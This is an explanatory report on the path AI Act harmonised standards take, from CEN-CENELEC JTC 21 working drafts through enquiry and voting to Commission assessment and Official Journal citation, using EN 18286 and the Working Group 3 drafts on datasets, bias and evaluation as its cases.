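# From CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 drafts to Official Journal citation under the AI Act

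## How a standard gains legal effect under the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its heaviest technical duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, including those for recruitment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request. Following such a standard can protect the provider of an AI system (the company that develops it and puts it on the market), but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union (OJEU).

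Under Article 15 of the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must design it to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The article gives no error rate or test procedure. Without a standard, the company chooses its own measures, documents its reasons, and risks a national authority finding the measures inadequate. If the Official Journal lists a standard on accuracy and the company follows it, the authority must presume that the software meets the accuracy requirement. In its published answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. They may still succeed, since the presumption is rebuttable.

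### Harmonised standard, citation and presumption of conformity

The AI Act uses the definitions and procedures in Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. The regulation defines a standard as a technical specification with which compliance is not compulsory. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body has adopted on the basis of a Commission request, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation. Under Article 10 of the regulation, the Commission issues a standardisation request, which the standards body may accept or decline. The Commission later assesses whether the documents the body produces comply with the request. If a standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal. This publication, known as citation, gives the standard's number and title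 but not its text.

Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives standards cited in the Official Journal their legal effect. High-risk systems that conform to them "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the Act's requirements for such systems, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (2024 wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*). The same paragraph also covers standards for general-purpose AI models, the large models that serve many different uses.

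The last phrase of the quotation determines how far the protection extends. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, on quality management, the first AI Act standard to be cited. A recruitment software company that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption of conformity for the accuracy of its rankings.

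EN 18286 also shows why adoption by CEN and CENELEC is not enough to give a standard legal effect. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's standards portal, already listed it as a published standard in July. Until October, a company could buy it and use it as evidence of good practice, but no authority had to presume conformity with the Act on that basis. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), also describes the presumption as conditional on publication in the Official Journal.

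Following a cited standard is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance by other means, but there is considerable practical pressure to use one. For example, under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider of certain biometric systems may assess its own product only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessment body. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption (European Commission, *Article 41*). These provisions do not yet fully affect high-risk providers, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules.

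### CEN, CENELEC and JTC 21

CEN is the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC is its counterpart for electrotechnical matters. Their members are national organisations, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France and DS in Denmark. Experts normally join the drafting through their own country's organisation, and the national organisations cast the votes.

In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint technical committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21. DS runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's task includes adopting suitable international standards and writing European ones. Its plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. The participants included consumer, trade union and small-business organisations, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial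 Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as "European Counsellors", who advise and observe but do not draft.

Portail Qualité lists five working groups:

- WG 1, a strategic advisory group
- WG 2, operational aspects, which wrote EN 18286 and is writing the risk management standard
- WG 3, engineering aspects
- WG 4, foundational and societal aspects
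- WG 5, cybersecurity

### The deliverables of Working Group 3

WG 3 officially "deals with technical aspects of engineering for AI", according to DIN's *Engineering aspects*. DIN's public project entries, which name the European group responsible for each draft, give more detail. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* entry for prEN 18284 assigns the datasets standard to WG 3 ("prEN" marks a draft, "EN" an adopted standard). Separate DIN entries also assign it the standards on bias, the evaluation of computer vision systems and the evaluation of language processing systems. ETUC's newsletter adds two supporting documents on terminology and two projects that the international bodies ISO and IEC lead.

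These entries do not assign an article of the Act to each project. The last column of the table matches each project's subject to the Act and to the areas in the Commission's request.

| Number | Subject | Related provision of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Article 10, data governance |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias in AI systems | Article 10, chiefly the duties to examine data for bias and correct it |
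| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Article 15, accuracy |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluation of language processing systems | Article 15, accuracy |
| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy of computer vision tasks | Supports prEN 18281 |
| ISO/IEC 23281 | Overview of language processing tasks | Supports ISO/IEC 23282 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events in AI systems | Article 12, record-keeping |
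| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks | Article 15, robustness |

The datasets draft covers training, validation and test data, and defines ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and completeness. The bias draft covers bias that comes from an algorithm's design as well as from data. The two evaluation standards deal with how to measure the quality of a system's results, including which metrics to use and how to interpret them.

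WG 4 is responsible for the general standards on accuracy and robustness, which matter most for Article 15. They belong to its "AI trustworthiness framework", EN 18229, whose part numbers are easy to confuse because they have changed. In December 2025 the framework had two parts, and EN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 Portail Qualité listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and EN 18229-2 was the transparency standard. Accuracy is now covered by a new project, EN 18229-4, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry. DIN gives the same starting date for EN 18229-5, on robustness, and names WG 4 as responsible for both. One DIN entry for part 2 still has the old title, although its abstract is about transparency.

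WG 3 also has some part in that work. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, invited specialists to contribute to the framework through either group. It also identifies the framework as the response to the Commission's request on logging, which suggests a supporting role for the ISO/IEC logging standard in WG 3's list. For the recruitment software company, the likely outcome is a general accuracy standard from WG 4, with a WG 3 standard on language processing supplying the measurement methods.

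### The two standardisation requests

The Commission made its first request, M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. CEN and CENELEC accepted it and had until April 2025 to adopt the standards. In September 2024 they told the Commission of significant delays. By then the request, which was based on the proposed Act, no longer matched the final text.

The Commission therefore replaced M/593 with a second request, M/613, formally C(2025) 3871. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) keeps the same ten areas of work: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The new deadline was August 2026, according to the JTC 21 presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).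 One copy of the decision gives the deadline as 31 August 2025, which is almost certainly an error, because that date is only ten weeks after the decision and the same document requires progress reports every three months.

The Commission's standardisation request M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. A harmonised standard is by definition adopted on the basis of a Commission request, so if CEN and CENELEC adopt a WG 3 standard after that date, the Commission would presumably have to extend M/613 or issue a new request.

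Annex II of M/613 sets out what the standards must contain. Several of its conditions bear directly on WG 3:

- **Datasets.** The standards must cover every element of Article 10. A standard that covers only some of the relevant requirements must state what it leaves out.
- **Accuracy.** The word means a system's capability to perform the task for which its makers designed it. Statistical accuracy, such as the share of correct classifications, is only one possible measure. Providers must select, declare and validate their metrics and levels, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
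- **Particular kinds of system.** Where justified, the standards must supply metrics specific to certain systems and their intended purpose. This is the opening for separate standards on computer vision and language processing.
- **Verification.** Where applicable, a standard must include test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. General advice on good practice would not satisfy this condition.
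- **State of the art.** The standards must reflect accepted good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage.

Each harmonised standard also needs an annex that maps its clauses to the Act (called Annex Z in the request and Annex ZA in the finished standards). A clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the requirements that the other standard addresses. If WG 4's accuracy standard only pointed to prEN 18281 for the testing of vision systems, any presumption of conformity on that point would have to come from prEN 18281 and its own citation in the Official Journal.

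The request also allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC texts only where these are compatible with the Act's definitions, objectives and approach. WG 3 draws heavily on such texts. The Commission has already concluded that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, did not align with the Act, and requested a new European standard, which became EN 18286. ISO/IEC 23282 will have to meet the same compatibility condition to support a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

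### Two rulings of the Court of Justice

Private organisations write these standards, usually sell them, and cannot compel anyone to follow them. The Court of Justice of the European Union has nevertheless treated cited standards as part of EU law.

*James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14), which the Court of Justice decided in October 2016, began as a contract dispute between an Irish builder and its supplier. The builder had bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin and sued after the building cracked. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for aggregates, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had the power to interpret it. The Court held that it did, because a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law, since its provisions determine whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity. In the Court's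 view, private authorship did not change this, because the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has no such legal effect until the Commission publishes the reference.

Under that reasoning, the Commission's assessment matters because citing AI standards without examining them would weaken the Court's grounds for accepting private drafting. The judgment also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the contract. By analogy, a presumption under the AI Act would probably not settle a customer's claim that recruitment software had failed to perform as promised.

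In the second case, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused on copyright grounds. On 5 March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosing cited standards because they form part of EU law, and people should be able to learn what the law requires and check whether others comply. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

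The recitals of M/613 acknowledge the ruling and state that the public may request access to the AI standards that result from the request. However, the judgment dealt with finished standards. JTC 21's ongoing projects remain subject to confidentiality rules, though anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during public enquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standards development. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho later called on the Commission, on 27 November 2026, to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

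### The route in outline

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, and CEN and CENELEC accept it.
2. A JTC 21 working group drafts the standard.
3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft in a public enquiry.
4. The national members approve the final text in a formal vote. Under an exceptional measure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a positive enquiry can make this vote unnecessary.
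5. CEN and CENELEC publish the European standard.
6. The Commission completes its assessment of the standard against the request and the Act.
7. The Commission publishes the reference in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

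## Drafting, public enquiry and voting, 2023 to 2026

AI standards follow the general procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). Under that procedure, national members vote on a draft twice, first in a twelve-week public enquiry and then in an eight-week formal vote. Most of the delay to WG 3's own drafts on datasets, bias and computer vision came before the public enquiry, while experts were still writing them.

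### From working draft to published standard

The national members first adopt a project as a "new work item", and at least five of them must commit to taking part. They also accept a "standstill", meaning they may not publish national standards that conflict with the planned European one.

Experts in the working group then write successive working drafts and circulate them to JTC 21. The regulations set no time limit for this stage. The working group's convenor judges whether the experts agree, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*, a guide to the same procedure in CEN's work on transport systems.

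The chair of JTC 21, after consulting the committee's secretary, decides whether a draft is ready for enquiry. The chair must try for unanimity and, failing that, for consensus. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. One country's objection therefore does not necessarily block a draft. In case of doubt, the committee can decide by a majority of its national members, with the opposition on record. A draft without enough support stays with the working group. ETUC reported that in November 2025 Commission officials told JTC 21 they would also assess every requested standard before its enquiry.

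For the enquiry, the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre sends the draft to the national bodies. A national body can ask for four extra weeks, but only before the enquiry opens. Each body accepts comments from anyone in its country, sometimes setting an earlier deadline for them, and then approves, disapproves or abstains.

JTC 21 must decide what to do about each comment, though it can delegate the work to the working group. In practice, the draft's editor proposes an answer to every comment, experts who disagree file "reconsideration requests", and the group settles these in meetings. The regulations set no time limit for resolving comments either, but the calendar JTC 21 presented in November 2025 relies on strict limits.

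After a negative enquiry vote, the committee can revise the text and put it to a formal vote, or hold a second enquiry. If the second enquiry also shows no consensus, the rules do not allow a third. The committee must then abandon the project or consider publishing the text as another kind of document, such as a technical specification. Such a document could not serve as a harmonised standard.

Before the formal vote, the working group's convenor finalises the text and the committee approves it, according to CENELEC's *Formal Vote*. The eight-week vote cannot be extended. Members must give reasons for voting against and cannot attach conditions to a vote in favour. After the vote, CEN and CENELEC may correct only obvious editorial errors. In exceptional cases, the Technical Boards, which oversee the two organisations' standards programmes, may allow limited technical changes to avoid publishing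 a deficient standard. All other comments are deferred to the next review, which is due within five years. If the vote is negative, the Technical Boards decide what happens to the project.

If the vote is positive and no one has appealed, the Technical Boards note the approval and set the dates for publication and national adoption. The Management Centre issues the final text in English, French and German. The national bodies then normally have six months to adopt it as an identical national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

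Four projects on WG 3's list take a slightly different path because ISO and IEC lead the drafting. CEN and CENELEC can then approve the text in parallel, so the international ballot and the European enquiry run together. Translation can add time. ISO registered the draft on AI system logging on 17 September 2025, but the ballot was not due to open until 18 November, according to ETUC.

### How CEN and CENELEC count the votes

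Each national member has one vote, and abstentions do not count. In CEN, a European standard has to pass two tests:

- At least 55% of the votes cast must be in favour.
- The countries in favour must have at least 65% of the combined population of all the countries that voted.

CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes cast and 71% of the weighted votes. Its weights range from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the largest countries. JTC 21 is a joint committee, but ETUC's account of the vote on prEN 18286 refers to the number of members in favour and weighted population, which are CEN's criteria.

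For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice. The first count includes all 34 members, and the second includes only the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which represent the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Liechtenstein is also in the EEA but has no member in CEN. CEN's *Voting policy* explains the second count as a way to comply with Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, which amended the EU's law on standardisation. The rule applies to decisions launched since 10 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), so it covers the enquiries and formal votes on the AI standards.

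The EEA count carries more weight when the two results differ:

- If a draft passes both counts, CEN adopts it and all members must implement it.
- If it passes only the EEA count, CEN still adopts it. It binds the EEA members and any other members that voted in favour.
- If it passes only the count of all members, the Technical Board discusses it. Without a consensus there, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

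The following vote is invented, but it uses the real population figures from the regulations. All 34 members vote, and only Germany, France and Italy vote against.

| Count | Members in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 31 of 34 (91.2%) | 417.3 of 628.3 million (66.4%) | Passes |
| EEA members | 26 of 29 (89.7%) | 245.1 of 456.2 million (53.7%) | Fails |

In the EEA count, three large countries can therefore defeat a draft that the other 26 support. If Italy voted in favour instead, the share of the EEA population in favour would rise to 66.7% and the draft would pass. If Italy abstained, its population would be excluded from the total, the share would be 61.7%, and the draft would still fail.

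### Why the drafts fell behind

At the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. WG 3's own appeals for help support this explanation. Its convenor, James Davenport of the University of Bath, asked for more experts, especially on dataset governance. He marked the part on measures of bias "help welcomed" in his slides on the bias draft (*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). At the end of 2025, ETUC still reported that the datasets draft needed more contributions. At that point, WG 3 expected working drafts on datasets and bias around the turn of the year, about eight months after the original deadline for finished standards.

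Resolving disagreements also took time. WG 2 had to work through more than 400 reconsideration requests on its risk management draft before the public saw it. Because different groups were writing standards that have to work together, JTC 21 set up a "technical coherence forum" to look for inconsistent terms, gaps and overlaps. Some drafts also needed substantial changes after the Commission reviewed them. WG 5, for example, began a comprehensive redraft of the cybersecurity standard in late 2025.

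Other projects drew on the same experts. On 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards postponed the registration of any new JTC 21 project not directly linked to the Commission's request. A working group must finish the enquiry on its requested standards, including resolving comments, before it can start anything new. ETUC describes the decision as supporting the delivery of the harmonised standards, which suggests that the boards thought the wider work programme was taking capacity away from them.

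### The acceleration measures of October 2025

At their meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025, the Technical Boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed any requested AI standard that received a positive enquiry vote to be published without a formal vote. They aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards did not name the six drafts in their public statement.

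The ordinary rules already let a committee skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, but only if it has accepted no changes to the technical content. Under the October measure, CEN-CENELEC would defer the enquiry comments to the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start work on immediately after the first was published. A national body or consumer group could therefore point out a serious technical fault during the enquiry and still see it in the first edition.

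The boards justified the package by citing the urgent demand for standards to support the AI Act. They called it exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted "institutional partners" and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standardisation. They also argued that the process would remain open, because the working groups would see each of the six drafts and could make final comments, and the enquiry would be open to all national members and stakeholders as usual. Commission officials said in November that they supported the measures.

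ETUC reports that some experts in JTC 21's working groups had "concerns" about the boards' decisions. It says the JTC 21 chair responded with an implementation plan, prepared with the convenors and project leaders, that took these concerns into account. Its brief account does not specify the concerns or the plan's contents. Judging from the measures themselves, the likely points of dispute were that most working group members would lose their part in writing the six drafts, and that a positive enquiry vote would remove the members' chance to vote on a corrected text.

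Before the October package, Corporate Europe Observatory had raised related issues in a complaint to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting, and that the public should be able to see the experts' affiliations and the working documents. A small group drawn from already active experts would do nothing to correct such an imbalance.

The European Commission rejected the charge of industry dominance in its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman. It cited a JTC 21 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts, and noted that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads WG 2. It also considered a central role for industry reasonable because the work requires technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. The survey is useful but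 not conclusive, as it received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and ETUC cautions that the sample may not be fully representative. It also does not measure how much of the text each group writes.

In its reply, the Commission also relied on the public enquiry. The October measures weaken this safeguard, because comments on an approved draft would not change the first edition. The enquiry vote is still a check, as became clear soon afterwards when the first AI standard went through it.

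### EN 18286 and the full route

On 14 October 2025, the day the Technical Boards' meeting began, WG 2 unanimously agreed its draft of the quality management standard, prEN 18286. It was the first draft to go to public enquiry under the Commission's request. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, so it opened on 30 October if it ran for the usual twelve weeks.

The national members did not approve the draft, which fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population they represented. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. ETUC, which reported the result, gives no vote figures and does not say why members voted against. The October measures may have contributed, because a positive result could have led to publication without further changes, which gave members that wanted changes a reason to vote no.

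The negative result ruled out direct publication, so EN 18286 needed a formal vote. The editor proposed answers to all the comments, and WG 2 scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March to discuss the requests for reconsideration. The iTeh Standards online catalogue records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. If the vote lasted eight weeks, it opened on 16 April, about six weeks after the London meeting.

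This time the members approved the text. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June and again gives no vote figures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced publication at the end of July, nine months after the enquiry opened.

The text changed between the two votes. The October draft's scope covered organisations that provide AI systems in general. The later scope adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, and no longer mentions "improvement" of the quality management system. If the members had approved the October draft and JTC 21 had used the shortcut, such revisions would have had to wait for the next version.

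The case offers some support to both sides of the dispute. The members showed they could stop a draft at enquiry, as the boards had said. They also rejected a text that the working group had backed unanimously, so agreement among the drafters is a poor guide to what the national bodies will accept, especially when an even smaller group has finished the draft. The full route proved fairly quick, as the members approved a revised text less than five months after the enquiry closed.

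### The latest recorded stage of each WG 3 draft

WG 3's drafts on datasets and bias were well behind EN 18286. Experts reviewed both in a three-day workshop in Delft in early January 2026 and were still adjusting them in February. WG 3 then aimed to submit them to the Commission by 15 June for assessment before the public enquiry.

The table combines ETUC's reports from November 2025 to February 2026 with Portail Qualité's list of July 2026. Neither source gives the drafts' stages as of December 2026, and some drafts may have advanced since July.

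| Draft | Last recorded stage | Enquiry dates and result |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284, datasets | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026; still under development in July | No enquiry recorded |
| prEN 18283, bias | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026; still under development in July | No enquiry recorded |
| prEN 18281, computer vision evaluation | Working draft consultation until 17 December 2025; still under development in July 2026 | No enquiry recorded |
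| prEN 18288, computer vision taxonomy | Working draft consultation until 17 December 2025; still under development in July 2026 | No enquiry recorded |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282, language processing evaluation | Approved with comments after a committee draft consultation that ended on 12 December 2025; still under development in July 2026 | No enquiry recorded |
| ISO/IEC 23281, language processing tasks | Approved with comments after a committee draft consultation that ended on 12 December 2025 | No enquiry recorded |
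| prEN ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Enquiry held; still under development in July 2026 | 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026; no result recorded |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, robustness of neural networks | International ballot | Ballot until 27 April 2026; no result recorded |

Approval of the two language processing texts "with comments" was a step within ISO and IEC's drafting process and did not replace the European enquiry. The logging draft is the only one in the table with a recorded European enquiry.

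M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, which leaves very little time for any draft that has not yet reached enquiry. A twelve-week enquiry that opened on Monday 7 December 2026 would close on 1 March, one day too late even for direct publication under the October measures. If the draft moved at the pace of EN 18286, it would be published in September 2027.

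## The Commission's assessment and the first citation, 2025 to 2026

Outside consultants have traditionally advised the Commission on whether to cite a European standard. For the AI Act, the Commission chose to assess the standards itself.

### HAS assessment by outside consultants

Harmonised standards assessment (HAS) consultants work under contract to the Commission and compare a draft with the relevant law and the standardisation request. They report while experts can still change the text. In answers on electromagnetic compatibility standards, CEN-CENELEC (2021) described one assessment of the committee draft and another of the later draft for enquiry. Some experts complained that the same consultant had given contradictory assessments at the two stages. CEN-CENELEC advised committees to answer each comment in writing and send the answers with the next draft.

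The consultants only inform the Commission's decision, so a negative report does not itself block a standard. The report's practical effect depends on when it arrives. Before the formal vote, the committee can still revise the draft. Once the vote starts, only the annexes that link the standard to the law and to other standards can change. If a fault is found in the main text after that, the committee has to correct it in an amendment or a new edition, and the Commission may meanwhile cite only part of the standard or refuse to cite it.

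In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that quality problems leading to rejection or further revision were "a common situation" when it relied on outside consultants, but it gave no failure rate.

### Assessment by the AI Office

In the same reply, the Commission said it would use its own staff to assess the AI standards. Two units of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the AI Act, do this work with support from the Joint Research Centre. The Commission said it could still call on HAS consultants where it lacks expertise. Their use for EN 18286 remains unconfirmed, because the Commission replied before the members had approved that standard and the Ombudsman's later summary of the case does not mention consultants.

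The arrangement should reduce the risk of contradictory advice. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 at the time of the reply, and five came from the AI Office's "Regulation and Compliance" unit, which also takes part in the assessment. They can warn the drafters about a problem months before a vote. But a unit that has advised on a draft for years may find it harder to reject the result than an outside consultant would.

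The Commission also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and meets the legal requirements. In practice, it is difficult to separate the legal requirements from the technical content, because an official has to make a technical judgement to decide whether a test is good enough to show compliance with Article 15.

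### The checklist

The AI Office uses the checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission agreed for HAS consultants. The Commission drew the Ombudsman's attention to six of the checklist's criteria, 1.2.13 to 1.2.18. The table pairs them with faults that a clause on testing the robustness of a computer vision system might contain. The faults are invented, not taken from a WG 3 draft.

| Criterion | What the standard must do | Illustrative fault |
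|---|---|---|
| 1.2.13 | Set requirements that are coherent with EU legislation | The clause treats image noise as the whole of robustness, although Article 15 also covers errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems |
| 1.2.14 | Use clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices | The provider may choose the amount of noise and the acceptable loss of accuracy after seeing the results |
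| 1.2.15 and 1.2.16 | Avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably | The clause declares that any system losing less than five percentage points of accuracy satisfies Article 15 |
| 1.2.17 | Provide reproducible and appropriate tests that can show compliance objectively | The clause omits the noise settings and the number of test images |
| 1.2.18 | Set requirements for the product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources | Only an engineer with five years' experience may run the test |

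A robustness test without a fixed threshold may be acceptable. A single threshold would make little sense for both a camera that detects road obstacles and software that sorts scanned documents. M/613 already calls for providers to select and declare their own accuracy levels. A standard could treat robustness the same way, letting providers set the threshold but specifying how they choose and test it.

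Suppose the provider of the road camera declares before testing, based on its risk assessment, that the camera must recognise at least 90% of obstacles under a specified amount of noise. The standard requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach that level. In the test, the camera recognises 91% of obstacles.

- With 10,000 independent images, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The lower end is 90.4%, and the camera passes.
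- With 200 images, the margin is about 4 points. The lower end is 87.0%, and the camera fails.

Both tests would produce the same headline result of 91% if there were no rule on sample size and confidence. Such a rule would let another laboratory repeat the test and check the declared level for itself. The Commission would still have to judge whether the standard's instructions for choosing that level were strict enough, because a provider could otherwise declare 60% and pass easily.

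Criterion 1.2.18 fits product standards such as those of WG 3 better than it fits EN 18286. A quality management standard has to set requirements for a company, and Article 17 of the Act expressly includes resource management. The Commission presumably read the criterion in light of Article 17, since a literal reading would have ruled out the standard the Commission had requested.

### The review of February 2025

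The Commission first applied the checklist to the AI standards in February 2025, two months before the original deadline for their adoption. About a dozen officials from the AI Office, another digital policy team and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the drafts. They found three main kinds of problem:

- the level of detail, or "granularity", of the technical requirements
- the links between the standards
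- the structure and scope of individual standards

The Commission's reply does not break down these results by draft or explain whether the requirements were too general or too detailed. The problem with links between standards is easier to relate to WG 3, because its evaluation standards have to supply the measurement methods for WG 4's accuracy standard. If each draft assumed that the other would specify the test data, a company could follow both and still not know which data to use.

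The review gave the experts a clearer idea of what the Commission expected, but it did not approve any draft. The Commission also described it as practice for its own staff and concluded from it that they could carry out the final assessments.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not suit Article 17

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management, because of "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and the purpose of the management system.

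ISO/IEC 42001 uses the usual ISO definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation considers in relation to its own objectives. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For example, recruitment software might wrongly reject a small group of qualified applicants without its provider losing any customers. A company concerned mainly with its commercial objectives could give this a low priority, but under the Act the harm to the applicants counts regardless of its effect on the business.

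ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation govern its AI activities according to its own policies and objectives, whereas a quality management system under Article 17 must ensure compliance with the Act. A company can therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still fail to meet the requirements of Article 17.

The finding does not disqualify the ISO/IEC texts on WG 3's list. A method for measuring a translation system's accuracy depends less on the definition of risk than a management system does. The difficulty is more likely to arise where a text sets out how providers should choose a metric or an acceptable error rate, because that choice depends on whose risks the provider considers.

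### Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274

The Commission cited EN 18286 without restriction in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 of 12 October 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that the citation took effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the decision. The Commission announced the citation five days later.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a month after the formal vote closed. The citation therefore came 94 days after adoption and 125 days after the vote closed. The Commission had been following the text for much longer, so these figures do not measure the whole assessment.

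The decision appeared in the L series of the Official Journal, which contains legislation. The Commission used to cite harmonised standards in the C series, which contains information and notices, but changed the practice after the *James Elliott* ruling.

### Annex ZA and the wording of Article 40(1)

EN 18286 responds to the quality management part of the Commission's request, so its Annex ZA has to cover Article 17. That article requires a provider to have, among other things, written procedures for design control, testing, data management, incident reporting and monitoring after the product's release.

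The requirements for the AI system itself, in Articles 9 to 15, fall outside that coverage. In a notice that CEN-CENELEC published, the consumer organisation ANEC said that EN 18286 addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard addresses these as part of a company's management system. A recruitment software company could have a sound procedure for checking its training data and still use data that under-represent older applicants. EN 18286 would help the company show that its procedure complied, but the company would have to prove separately that the data met Article 10.

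Article 17 also requires the provider to identify, in its quality management system, the technical standards it will apply. Where harmonised standards do not cover all the relevant requirements, as is still the case for datasets and accuracy, the provider must set out other means of compliance.

The citation's legal effect is also unclear. For high-risk systems, the 2024 wording of Article 40(1) limits the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3, which covers the obligations of providers and others. The European Commission described the presumption in a recital of M/613 as covering Articles 9 to 15, even though the same request asked for a quality management standard.

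On a literal reading of Article 40(1), following EN 18286 creates no presumption of conformity with Article 17. The wording gives this reading considerable support. It expressly mentions the obligations for general-purpose AI models in another chapter, so the legislators could have mentioned Section 3 if they had wanted to include it. It also refers to *systems* that conform to standards, whereas companies are what conform to a quality management standard.

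The standard's purpose favors a broader reading. The Commission requested it to support Article 17 and then cited it under the AI Act. In the conformity assessment for high-risk systems, the provider or an outside body must check that quality management complies with Article 17. A citation that gave no presumption of conformity would do little to simplify that check.

The Commission's power to cite EN 18286 is easier to establish. Article 10(6) of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 refers to requirements in the corresponding EU legislation as a whole, which includes Article 17 of the AI Act. The citation's legal effect under the AI Act is uncertain. National authorities may well accept EN 18286 in practice, but a company could not be sure that a court would apply the presumption of conformity.

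WG 3's standards do not raise this problem, because Articles 10, 12 and 15 are all in Section 2.

### Restrictions, formal objections and withdrawal

The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction that excludes particular clauses from the presumption of conformity. The standard's text stays the same, and a company may still follow the excluded clauses, but doing so does not give it the presumption.

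Restrictions can become very detailed. A list of construction standards on the website of ÚNMZ, the Czech standards office, gives more than twenty exclusions for one standard, from whole clauses to single sentences and a line in a table. The technical committee preferred to revise the standard rather than apply them all. For a WG 3 standard, a restriction would work best if the fault lay in one self-contained clause, such as an optional metric. If every test depended on a faulty definition, removing that definition would leave little a company could use.

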